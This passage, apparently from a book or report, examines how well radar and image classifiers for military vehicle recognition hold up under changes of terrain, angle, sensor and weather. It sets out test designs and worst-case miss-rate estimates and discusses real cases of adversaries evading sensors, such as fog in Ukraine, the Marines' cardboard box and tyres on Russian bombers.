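Neural networks now reach about 99% under MSTAR's standard condition. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reached 98.7% with only five labelled images of each vehicle type, after first training a large model on about 320,000 unlabelled radar images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of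 the time. The ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types to identify them, and these differences hold in both the training and the test images.

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more varied collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A drone-mounted radar observed the vehicles in five kinds of terrain, at four depression angles, in two frequency bands and with four polarisations (orientations of the radio waves sent and received). They tested ten classifiers under one standard condition and five extended ones. Among 40 types, a random guess would be right 2.5% of the time.

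| Difference between training and test images | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random division of all images) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Terrain: sand and bare soil in training; city, factory and woodland in the test | 19,584 | 33.6% |
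| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The extended tests also had fewer training images, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy but not most of it. The polarisation and depression angle tests had the same numbers of training and test images as each other, yet the best accuracy was 84.6% for polarisation and 43.1% for depression angle.

The last column shows the best result in each row, and no single classifier achieved all of them. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the standard test, 96.4%, scored only 19.5% on new terrain. Several classifiers beat the new-terrain leader on the standard test, where it scored 89.1%. A buyer who chose by standard accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier for a unit about to move to a city.

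The 96.4% may be too high, because the standard test of ATRNet-STAR divides images randomly between the training and test sets. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and a random division puts such images in both sets.

Standard scores have continued to rise. On a split that combines ATRNet-STAR with MSTAR's ten vehicles, the best result rose from 85.2% in the 2025 benchmark to 98.4% in the work of Li and colleagues. In Shaya's experiments on changed terrain, however, a network trained on sand and bare soil correctly classified 96.8% of held-out images from the same terrain but only 22.8% of images from the city, factory and woodland. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the table because both figures come from the same trained network.

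Shaya then blanked out everything beyond an 80-pixel square around the vehicle, in both training and testing. Accuracy on new terrain rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 lost percentage points. Some background remained, since a typical vehicle's bounding box fills only about a third of such a square. Cropping also can't undo the effects of trees and buildings, which hide parts of vehicles and add reflections of their own, as Liu and colleagues show with images of one car in three settings.

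### What happens between the angles tested

Once a table lists accuracy at each angle, testers can reweight it as they would for weather. One network that Liu and colleagues trained on images taken at 15° correctly classified 63.2% of images taken at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. For a unit that takes 80% of its images at 30° and 10% at each of the steeper angles, the expected accuracy is 57.2%. The overall accuracy of 43.1% applies only to a mix with about a third of the images at each angle.

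Shaya ran a similar test with 9,200 training and validation images, where Liu and colleagues had used 24,361 training images. His results at the same three angles were 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4%. The larger set helped noticeably at 30° but not at all at 60°, though the two experiments also differed in other details.

He also tested whether training at several angles would help. Keeping the total number of images fixed, he trained networks on 14 sets of angles and tested each network at the angles left out. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, networks trained at two or three angles did no better than those trained at one. More angles might help if there were plenty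 of images for each, but Shaya did not test that.

A rule about the distance to the nearest training angle can't safely replace rows for individual angles, because the averages hide too much variation. At a distance of 15°, individual results ranged from 37% to 73%. A network trained at 30° was right 71% of the time at 45°, but one trained at 45° was right only 42% of the time at 60°. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that shadows and other image features change fastest at steep angles. Shadows are an unlikely cause, because they shorten most between 15° and 30°. A better candidate is layover, which makes the top of a vehicle appear displaced towards the radar. For a vehicle three metres tall, the displacement on the ground grows from 3.0 metres at 45° to 5.2 metres at 60°.

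### Vehicles missing from the training data

In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 vehicle types at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°, then tested it at 60°. He repeated this so that each type was missing from the 60° training images once. The network named the missing types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no 60° training images of any type. Adding 60° images of the other vehicles therefore made it worse at recognizing the missing ones. It labeled 89.5% of the missing types' images as one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°, while random labeling would have done so 75% of the time. Shaya attributes this to the network treating a steep view as evidence for one of those 30 types.

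It was right 68.6% of the time on the 30 types themselves, so a user who tried it on familiar vehicles would find it fairly competent at 60° and have no reason to suspect a problem.

These networks had been trained on the missing types from another angle. But a classifier that must choose from a fixed list of names will always misname a vehicle of an entirely new type. As with the munitions on runways, this counts as a miss only if users need to know the type.

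### The Air Force test of 2021

The experimental Air Force program was right perhaps 25% of the time after a change of sensor, which is another change that nobody aimed at the classifier. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the Defense One article about it, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in its news summary of 13 December 2021. The program is therefore almost five years old, so its accuracy indicates little about current models.

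Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that such failures happen when too many of the training images come from one vantage point. According to the article, developers can easily collect more pictures of pedestrians for a driverless car, but not of Chinese or Russian missiles.

The case is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Simpson gave only a rough figure in a spoken remark, and the article gives neither the number of trials nor the first sensor's accuracy. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Any one of these changes could have caused most of the errors, or two may have caused them together.

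### Designing tests for natural shift

A designed experiment separates such causes. With two sensors, two angles, and either one missile or several, there are eight combinations, and testers would run the same number of trials in each. Averaging over the other factors gives the effect of each one, and comparing combinations shows whether factors make each other worse. The invented recogniser misses 2% on clear days in the open. Clutter alone adds 6 percentage points and night alone adds 4, so someone who changed one factor at a time would predict a miss rate of 12% for night in clutter. The true figure is 20% because the two factors interact. The extended tests in ATRNet-STAR also change only one factor each, so they do not show the combined effect of new terrain and a new angle.

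**Sampling by condition** means fixing the number of trials in each row in advance and drawing encounters at random within the row. If testers instead draw 1,000 encounters at random from the tested mix, only about 20 will be in snow, so the estimate for that row will be imprecise. That imprecision hardly matters while snow's share is 2%, but at the winter share of 15% it raises the standard error of the average (the typical size of its sampling error) to about 2.0 percentage points. With 167 encounters in every row, the standard error falls to about 1.0. For the original mix, the two plans have nearly the same standard error, at 0.78 and 0.80.

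In this example, testers lose almost nothing by oversampling the rare conditions, provided they combine the rows using a declared mix. If they instead count the misses among all 1,000 trials, they will get a miss rate of about 18.5%, which is the average for a place where snow is as common as clear days in the open. Trials within a row must also be independent, as in the zero-failure test, so a hundred encounters with the same five trucks in one snowstorm don't count as a hundred independent trials.

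When there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, **combinatorial coverage** tests every combination of a few factors at a time. Suppose six factors matter, such as terrain, light, weather, depression angle, direction and vehicle type, and each has four levels. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible combinations. But there are only 15 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, which makes 240 pairs. Each trial covers 15 pairs, one for each choice of two factors, so at least 16 trials are needed. Sixteen are not enough to cover every pair with six factors, but around 20 well-chosen trials are. Covering all 1,280 combinations of levels from three factors would take at least 64 trials.

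The same count can reveal gaps in existing data. ATRNet-STAR includes all 40 vehicle types in three kinds of terrain but only 11 of them in woodland and on bare soil, so it covers 142 of the 200 pairs of vehicle and terrain. Liu and colleagues also collected most of their images in light wind and without rain or snow, so the dataset can contribute little to a row for rain, however varied it is in other ways.

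A single trial covers a pair but does not measure its miss rate. If the recogniser misses half of the trucks in some combination, one trial there will show no failure half of the time, and five trials will show none about 3% of the time. It makes sense to run the covering set a few times, look for combinations where the recogniser does worse than expected, and spend most of the remaining trials on those.

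### Watching for change after fielding

Testers can check the mix of conditions in service without knowing whether the recogniser was right. They log the weather, hour, place and camera angle of each encounter, compare each condition's share with the declared mix, and recalculate the average if the two mixes differ. Testers need to count separately the encounters that fit no row of the table, such as those in a dust storm. If their share grows, the table covers less of the recogniser's use.

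Changes within a row are harder to detect because somebody has to find out the right answers. Operators discover false alarms when they check them, but a missed truck raises no alarm, so reviewers must look at a random sample of everything the sensor recorded. If one object in a hundred is a vehicle, they will have to examine about 10,000 objects to find 100 vehicles.

Even a batch of 100 vehicles may be too small to reveal a large change quickly. Suppose the forecast miss rate is 7.35%, and the team agrees to investigate if the recogniser misses 16 or more of the 100. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than one batch in 300. But if the true rate had risen to 15.9%, a batch would trigger one only about half of the time, so a rate that had more than doubled could go unnoticed for one or two monthly reviews. The forecast also has to change with the season. The table predicts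 16 misses for the winter mix, so in winter the team should instead check whether the misses in each row exceed that row's rate.

The classifier's own confidence scores are easier to collect because they need no reviewers. But a team should not depend on them, as the Air Force program's confidence of 90% shows.

### The claim that testers can still make

After such a test, the manufacturer of the invented recogniser could publish the table, with the number of trials in each row, and add an average miss rate for a stated mix of conditions. If 167 trials per row had produced exactly the miss rates in the table, the claim for winter might read: "This version misses at most 17.5% of vehicles, at 95% confidence, when encounters with the listed vehicle types are 25% on clear days in the open, 15% on clear days in clutter, 20% at night in the open, 15% at night in clutter, 10% in fog or rain and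 15% in snow." A customer who expects a different winter can recalculate the average with other shares.

Retraining the model or moving its threshold voids the whole claim. So does a new sensor, unless testers show that it makes no difference. A new vehicle type or an untested angle puts the affected encounters outside the operating envelope, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer makes the claim, but the rest of the table still holds. Software can enforce some of these limits. Shaya proposes that a radar system compare the known angle of each image with the angles of its reference images of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. Changes of appearance within a row are more troublesome, because the claim can become false without anyone noticing until the next review. An enemy who chooses the conditions also voids the average, because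 the enemy, rather than the weather, then determines what share of encounters falls under each condition.

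## Enemies who choose conditions the classifier handles badly

An enemy who makes every trip in snow raises the invented recogniser's miss rate from 7.35% to 50%. Where it never snows, he can still raise it to 25% by waiting for fog or rain. Few enemies can choose their weather that freely, so testers need to work out how much choice a real enemy has, and what they can still claim about the recogniser however he uses that choice.

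### Fog in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, some forces have recently waited for bad weather because of drones. In the autumn of 2025 Russian troops were trying to take Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region whose defenders relied heavily on small drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) cites a high-ranking Ukrainian officer's estimate that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate the city in rain or fog, but no more than 10 in fair weather. The institute thinks the weather helped the advance but was not decisive, and gives more weight to months of strikes on Ukrainian supply roads.

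David Axe, a journalist who covers the war, wrote for the think tank CEPA that the Russians had kept their armoured vehicles parked until the thick fog of the cold months. Waiting for fog made them opportunistic adversaries towards the drones. Tanks in an assault under fog in December 2025 also carried extra armour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones finally beat the fog*, but such armour is meant to stop explosives, and the attackers relied on the fog to hide them.

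An attacker who uses bad weather may not be defeating a classifier, because the weather may instead keep the drone on the ground or leave its camera recording only mist. UA.NEWS's *Russians have intensified their offensive in the Huliaipole area* mentions winds of 23 to 26 metres per second, with fog and cloud, in November 2026. Axe's *Нова тактика Сил оборони може придушити великий російський наступ* cites a drone operator known as Kriegsforscher, who put visibility for ordinary cameras at 50 metres in November 2025.

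Most of these drones also had no software for detecting trucks. The Kyiv Independent describes the usual AI on small attack drones as "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot selects any object on the screen and the software keeps the drone flying towards it if the radio link fails. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a similar system on Russia's Tyuvik drones, which autonomously strike a target that the operator has chosen. If the pilot can't see a truck and so doesn't select it, the miss isn't a software error.

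The Ukrainian response fits this explanation, because units replaced the daylight cameras on many drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. Axe notes in his article for CEPA that Russian gains fell from around 27 square miles a day at the start of December 2025 to four by the end of the year, though much else could have contributed. A later attack is more direct evidence. On 13 November 2026, a Russian column with three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten lighter vehicles advanced under fog towards the village of Hruzke. Axe reports in *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті* that fog halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights that day, yet one regiment used larger drones with thermal cameras to hit ten vehicles. Most small attack drones still had daylight cameras because thermal ones cost more, as Axe points out in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian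 Tanks*.

There is less evidence about classifiers themselves. Axe (2025), in *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them*, says that drones with AI-assisted targeting picked out vehicles in poor visibility, which would make the software better than the pilot in fog, but he gives no success rate. There are figures for Maven, which fell from about 60% to 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book about Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Nobody chose the snow or the jungle to fool Maven, so both are natural shift. An enemy who learned of either weakness could exploit it, but none of these reports describes one who did.

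Testers should count the vehicles that pass while drones are grounded as well as those the recogniser misses. Suppose fog grounds half the drones, and the recogniser misses 25% of the vehicles that the other half fly over. If each vehicle would otherwise have met one drone, 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%, of the vehicles get past. A test that uses only recorded images will give a figure of 25%, because grounded drones record no images. Reports from the front have a similar gap. ArmyInform's *When the weather gets worse, they always start crawling forward* (2025) quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone group as saying that Russians use fog and snowfall to get closer, "but we spot them", though he can count only the ones his group spotted.

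### What the choice costs

Fog hides both sides, and Kirichenko, another journalist, reports that the fog that helped Russian troops infiltrate also let Ukraine rotate soldiers into the nearby Myrnohrad pocket. UNITED24 Media notes that winter can also expose troops, because bare trees give less cover, tracks reveal hidden positions, and cold can make thermal cameras more effective. Attackers who cannot see far also have trouble with obstacles. In the December assault that Euromaidan Press described, one Russian tank got stuck in an anti-tank ditch and the column soon came under fire.

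Slow movement can cancel much of the advantage. Suppose a truck passes under one drone at night in clutter, where the recogniser misses it 20% of the time. In snow the recogniser misses it 50% of the time, but the truck goes at half the speed, so two drones get a look at it. If the looks are independent, both miss it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The driver then gains only five percentage points from the snow, compared with the thirty in the table. With a third look the figure falls to 12.5%, and he would have done better at night. But looks in the same snowstorm probably tend to fail together, which would let him keep more of the advantage.

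Waiting for these conditions also limits how often an enemy can travel. Suppose a driver has one chance to travel each day, and the day's condition is drawn at random from the tested mix. A driver who insists on snow would travel about once in 50 days, and one who also accepts fog, rain and night in clutter would travel about once a week. Real weather comes in spells and varies from year to year. Axe's source counted 37 foggy days over the winter and spring after the fall of Pokrovsk, but only seven in the autumn of 2026 up to the Hruzke attack. Some missions can't wait, such as bringing ammunition to a unit that will run out tonight.

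Few trucks may get through even when the miss rate is high. Of 100 trips in the tested mix, about seven go unrecognised. If the enemy cancels every trip except those in snow, he makes two trips and one goes unrecognised. He loses fewer trucks but delivers far less. To deliver more, he has to reschedule the cancelled trips for when it snows, which means larger convoys on worse roads. The officer's estimate for Pokrovsk describes that kind of shift, with three or four times as many soldiers going in when the weather was bad.

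### The worst 15% of encounters

One way to model limited choice is to let the enemy choose any set of normal encounters that makes up at least a fixed share of the total. Suppose the minimum is 15%, and he chooses all the encounters in snow (2%), in fog or rain (5%) and at night in clutter (8%). Those 1,500 encounters produce 100 + 125 + 160 = 385 misses, a miss rate of 25.7%.

In general, let $\alpha$ be the smallest share to which he can confine himself. With $w_c$ as the tested share of condition $c$, $v_c$ as his own share and $m_c$ as the miss rate, his best result is

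$$M_\alpha = \max_{v} \sum_c v_c\, m_c \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le v_c \le \frac{w_c}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_c v_c = 1$$

The limit on $v_c$ means the enemy can make a condition at most $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was. When $\alpha$ is 15%, that is about 6.7 times, so snow can rise from 2% of his encounters to at most 13.3%.

| Share of normal encounters he can confine himself to | Conditions he uses | Miss rate |
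|---|---|---|
| 2% | Snow | 50.0% |
| 7% | Snow, fog or rain | 32.1% |
| 15% | The above and night in clutter | 25.7% |
| 35% | The above and clear day in clutter | 15.6% |
| 50% | The above and night in the open | 12.7% |
| 100% | All | 7.35% |

Investors know this quantity as conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. Here the outcomes are operating conditions and the loss is the miss rate. It has a second formula, which gives the same answer without a search over every possible mix:

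$$M_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_c w_c \max(m_c - \eta,\, 0) \right\}$$

The number $\eta$ is the cut-off between bad conditions and the rest. With $\alpha$ at 15% and $\eta$ at 20%, only two conditions lie above the cut-off, fog or rain by 5 percentage points and snow by 30. The formula gives 20% + (0.05 × 5% + 0.02 × 30%) / 0.15, which is again 25.7%, and no other cut-off gives a lower figure.

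The model's weakness is that it treats all conditions as equally easy to seek out. A real driver can make every trip at night but cannot make it snow, which is why the 20.85% for the enemy who controlled only hour and terrain was calculated differently. If testers know what the enemy can control, they should write down those limits and calculate directly from them. A single share is useful when they don't know the limits or when there are too many conditions to list.

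### Estimating it without a table

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate this figure when the conditions are too varied to list in a short table. Encounters might differ in hour, range, camera angle, cloud cover and vehicle type, and no two in the test may match on all five. The tester sees only a hit or a miss for each encounter, so he has to estimate the miss rate for encounters like it.

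The method divides the test data into several parts and works as follows:

1. Set one part aside. On the others, fit a second model that predicts the probability of a miss from the chosen attributes.
2. Use this model to pick out the 15% of encounters in the set-aside part with the highest predicted miss rates, and average the predictions over them.
3. Compare the predictions with what really happened in those encounters, and correct the average by the difference. If the model predicted 22% and the recogniser missed 27%, add five points.
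4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The third step keeps errors in the second model from passing straight into the estimate, so the estimate and its confidence interval are sound even if the second model learns fairly slowly.

That result assumes that the encounters are independent draws from one population and that the developers did not use them to train the recogniser. The second model's worst error must also shrink faster than the cube root of the number of encounters grows, so eight times as much data must at least halve it. Finally, no large block of encounters can share a miss rate exactly at the cut-off. The six-row table breaks this assumption because all encounters in a row have the same miss rate, so the method is better suited to continuous attributes such as range and angle. Small shares need a lot of data because the error bounds grow in proportion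 to $1/\alpha$.

Errors in the second model do not balance out either, because the true miss rate in whatever 15% it selects cannot be higher than in the worst 15%. A poor second model will therefore tend to make the recogniser look safer than it is. Encounters that never occurred in the test population, such as those in a sandstorm, have zero weight, so multiplying their weight cannot represent an enemy who chooses them.

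Li, Namkoong and Xia tried the method on four models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. On images taken up to 2013, all four were right about 60% of the time. DenseNet IRM had the best average loss, a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best estimated loss on the worst subpopulations of 11,483 older images. They then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time, against 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% of the time on images from Africa, against 31% to 33%. DenseNet IRM, which had the best average loss on the older images, had the lowest overall accuracy on the newer ones.

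This is one comparison of four models, and no enemy chose the later images, but it shows that ordinary test data can contain warning signs that don't show in the average. In a second study, on warfarin doses for 4,788 patients, the error in the worst 5% of cases was up to six times the average.

### Testing every condition

If testers set a minimum reliability for every condition, they do not have to guess how freely the enemy can choose among them. A classifier that is at least 0.90 reliable in each of six conditions is at least 0.90 reliable in any mix of them, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

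The zero-failure test is enough to support such a floor. Testers run 29 random trials in each of the six conditions, 174 in all, and pass the system only if it never fails. The six tests don't need a stricter standard than a single test would, even though each has its own chance of error, because the system must pass all of them. If the claim is false, the system's reliability is below 0.90 in at least one condition, and it passes all 29 trials in that condition at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, of the time. It therefore can't pass the whole test more often than that. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

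Good systems often fail this simple test. One that is truly 99% reliable in every condition gets through all 174 trials without a failure 0.99¹⁷⁴ of the time, or about 17%. It would pass much more often in a longer test that allows a failure or two, at the same 95% confidence.

| Rule in each of the six conditions | Total trials | Chance that a system 99% reliable everywhere passes |
|---|---|---|
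| 29 trials, no failures | 174 | 17% |
| 46 trials, at most one failure | 276 | 62% |
| 61 trials, at most two failures | 366 | 87% |

The argument changes if testers choose the conditions after seeing the results. Suppose they run 29 trials in each condition and define the operating envelope as the conditions that passed. Failing in one condition then no longer fails the whole system, and each bad condition has a separate chance of being included. If all six had a reliability just under 0.90, at least one would pass about 25% of the time, and the manufacturer would publish a false claim.

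The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error among the six tests:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/6)}{\ln 0.90} = 45.4$$

Each condition then needs 46 trials without a failure, or 276 in all. Alternatively, testers can treat the first 174 trials as a search and run 29 fresh trials in each condition that passed. If three conditions passed, the total is 261 trials. Testers don't need to correct the fresh results if the manufacturer withdraws the whole claim after any failure in the fresh trials.

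Neither method protects users in the conditions left out of the envelope. Suppose the envelope contains clear days in the open, clear days in clutter, and night in the open. An enemy who learns this will travel at night in clutter, where the recogniser misses 20% of vehicles. The envelope helps its users only if they stop relying on the recogniser in conditions outside it, or use another sensor in those conditions.

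### When the enemy's conditions are finer

The floor holds when encounters are drawn at random within a condition. It does not hold against an enemy who can also choose among encounters within that condition, such as the driver who keeps to roads where the drone sees his truck only from the one angle the classifier handles badly.

A claim about the miss rate across a whole condition still limits the miss rate in part of it. If the miss rate is at most 10% overall, it is at most $0.10/s$ in a part that makes up a share $s$ of the condition. The limit is 20% for half of the condition and 40% for a quarter. A recogniser can miss everything in a part that makes up a tenth or less and still satisfy the claim. If the part makes up 2% of the condition, there is a 56% chance that the 29 trials include no example of it.

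Testers can split the conditions further, but zero-failure tests soon become almost impossible to pass. With 300 rows and 29 trials in each, a system would need a reliability of about 99.992% in every row to have an even chance of passing. Li, Namkoong and Xia's method works better with fine divisions because it pools similar encounters, but it can only use recorded attributes. If the test log has no column for viewing direction, the second model cannot identify the direction from which the classifier performs badly.

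### Searching between the tested conditions

Viewing direction, range and light vary continuously, so no test can cover every value. If the recogniser fails across a 7° band of directions, testing every 5° around the truck will include at least one direction in that band, and takes 72 images. Repeating those tests at every combination of 18 depression angles and 20 ranges takes 25,920 images. Testers therefore often search for failures with a program that uses the recogniser's score on one image to choose the next.

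*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) did this with three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, which could be turned to any position and rendered as an image. The classifiers readily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in about 97% of all possible poses. Of the poses that fooled one classifier, more than 99% also fooled two others trained on the same photographs. This overlap is to be expected if classifiers fail on nearly every pose, because almost any pose will then fool them all.

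The 97% also includes buses lying on their roofs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says the adversary in this experiment can change the pose in any way and has full knowledge of the model. A truck driver can't choose any pose he likes and doesn't have that knowledge. Testers should search only the poses that a truck on its wheels can present to a drone at its usual height. They may still use the recogniser's internal workings, even if the enemy has no copy, because this only makes their search more thorough than his.

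*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) and its companion, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), move the camera instead of the object. They search for whole regions of viewpoints that the classifier handles badly, then continue training it on images from those regions. Regions matter more than single viewpoints because a drone never returns to exactly the same place and a driver could not exploit one exact angle. This training produces a new model, so testers have to search again.

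Many encounters unfold over time, as the fog thickens or the drone turns. Adaptive stress testing searches through such sequences in a simulator. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. At each step a search program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, the program looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

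$$\max_{a_1, \ldots, a_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure}$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulated world. The search needs no access to the inside of the system. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures of one system that another avoids, which would suit a comparison between a retrained recogniser and its predecessor. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, discovered more probable failures than an older tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

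Tests for natural shift should look for the most probable failure, but an opportunistic enemy looks for conditions in which the classifier is most likely to fail, even if they are rare. In the invented recogniser's table, clutter causes the most misses, 160 per 10,000 encounters by day and another 160 by night, so a search for probable failures would start there. Snow causes only 100 because it is rare, but the enemy would wait for it. To imitate him, testers can leave out the probabilities of whatever he controls, such as the hour and the road, and keep those of what he doesn't, such as gusts that tilt the camera.

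Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find situations in which no system could have avoided failure, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They built knowledge of the driving task into the rewards and obtained a more varied set of failures. For a vehicle recogniser, the equivalent of an unavoidable failure is a truck parked behind a barn. Testers should exclude such cases from the search but count them in the miss rate, since the truck still goes undetected.

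If a search finds a bad band, the testers have found a real weakness, provided the simulator's images resemble the real sensor's. If it finds nothing, there may still be a bad band that is narrow, with normal scores right up to its edge. Testers could rule that out only if they knew how quickly the score can change. Suppose the recogniser reports a truck when its score is above 0.5, every image on a 5° grid scores at least 0.7, and the score can change by no more than 0.05 per degree. No direction is more than 2.5° from a tested one, so every score in between is at least 0.575, still above the threshold. Usually nobody has a trustworthy limit of this kind for a large neural network classifying real scenes.

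### The claim that remains

Suppose testers run 167 trials in each of the six conditions and get the miss rates in the table. Snow has the highest 95% upper limit, about 57%. The manufacturer can then claim: "This version misses at most 57% of vehicles of the listed types, at 95% confidence, no matter how encounters are divided among these six conditions." The claim needs no correction for testing six conditions, because it can be false only if the upper limit for the condition with the highest true miss rate is too low.

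Few customers will buy a recogniser with a reliability floor of 43%. If the manufacturer had excluded snow from the operating envelope before the trials, fog or rain would set the upper limit on the failure rate, at about 32%. If it excludes snow after seeing the results, correcting for that selection raises the limit to about 35%. In both cases, the customer needs another way to find trucks in snow.

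The claim also has to include how finely the testers divided the conditions. These six distinguish day from night, open ground from clutter, and three kinds of weather. Within each condition, the limit applies only to the mix of ranges, viewing angles and vehicle types that the testers sampled, so a driver who can choose his angle may do better than 57%. If the enemy can choose the angle, the table needs separate rows for different angles.

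A new camera also changes the rows. Thermal cameras might bring the miss rate in fog down to 5%, and the enemy would then look for the new worst condition, perhaps a hot afternoon when the ground is as warm as the engines. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert quoted in Axe's article for CEPA, estimated that the cycle of new drones and new defences in Ukraine takes between two weeks and three months, so testers may have to remeasure the floor several times a year. The floor also applies only to vehicles that look like the ones in the trials, and a crew can change a vehicle's appearance in an afternoon with paint and netting.

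## Enemies who alter the target without a copy of the classifier

An adversary without a copy of the classifier can improvise with paint, netting, branches or strange ways of moving, which change what a sensor records. He has to guess which features of a target the classifier responds to, but even a crude guess can work. People on Twitter fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, with such things as a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Gilmer and colleagues, who collected the pictures, presume that these people had no special knowledge of machine learning.

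### The Marines and the cardboard box

A military example comes from Squad X, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to give infantry squads artificial intelligence "as a true partner" (DARPA, 2019). Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, heard the story from Phil Root, the programme's former manager, and recounts it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA wanted a system that could identify people in cities and detect anyone approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to a book passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear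 cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* (2023).

Eight Marines tried to avoid detection by the system, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches stripped from a fir tree. Scharre says the system failed because its training data showed people walking, not somersaulting or dressed as trees. Futurism quotes him as saying that a human would easily have seen through these tricks.

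The Marines had an advantage that most enemies lack, because they had supplied the training data and knew that it consisted of people walking. The evidence is only one man's recollection. Task & Purpose says that the system could identify a walking person but gives no success rate for people who approached normally during the test, and a broken sensor would also have failed to detect anyone. Futurism notes that the date of the test is unclear. Scharre warned that the result did not show what such systems could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about current ones.

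### Tyres on Russian bombers

The Marines at least found out whether their tricks had worked. In late August 2023, satellite images began to show odd coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, and sharper images showed that they were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports at least eight bombers with tyres on the fuselage and, in some cases, the wings.

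The article suggested that the tyres were most likely meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with a stored one and abort the attack if the two don't match. Its main evidence was that the tyres appeared soon after Ukraine first used a new version of its Neptune missile, which has a seeker of this kind, against a target on land. No tyres had appeared after earlier raids on the base by crude drones. The article said that the tyres might have another purpose and that their effectiveness was unknown.

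A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned tyres at a public event, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She described a picture of a plane from above and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated her remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose.

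In that passage, Moore named no country, missile or failure rate. Her point was that users need to be able to retrain models quickly. Her remark is evidence that tyres cause trouble for some image classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about a missile seeker that matches a scene to a stored picture. It also doesn't establish why Russian crews put the tyres there.

The survival of the bombers would not show whether the tyres worked either. The land-attack Neptune had a claimed range of about 250 miles, so it would have needed changes to reach Engels-2. If no missile with a suitable seeker ever arrived, the tyres have not been tested. Crews used them even though they had to take them off before every flight and put them back afterwards, and even though a small drone could have set them alight. This suggests that somebody expected the tyres to work.

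### Why a fixed procedure can be sampled

A tester doesn't need to know Russian intentions to photograph aircraft with and without tyres and count how often a classifier misses each. Whether the count predicts anything depends on an argument that Gilmer and colleagues make about which side moves first:

1. An enemy who alters targets without reference to the defender's classifier follows some procedure, even if it is only "use whatever is in the yard".
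2. That procedure produces some inputs more often than others, and would do so in the same proportions if the defender had a different classifier. It therefore defines a fixed distribution of inputs.
3. The defender can collect samples from this distribution.

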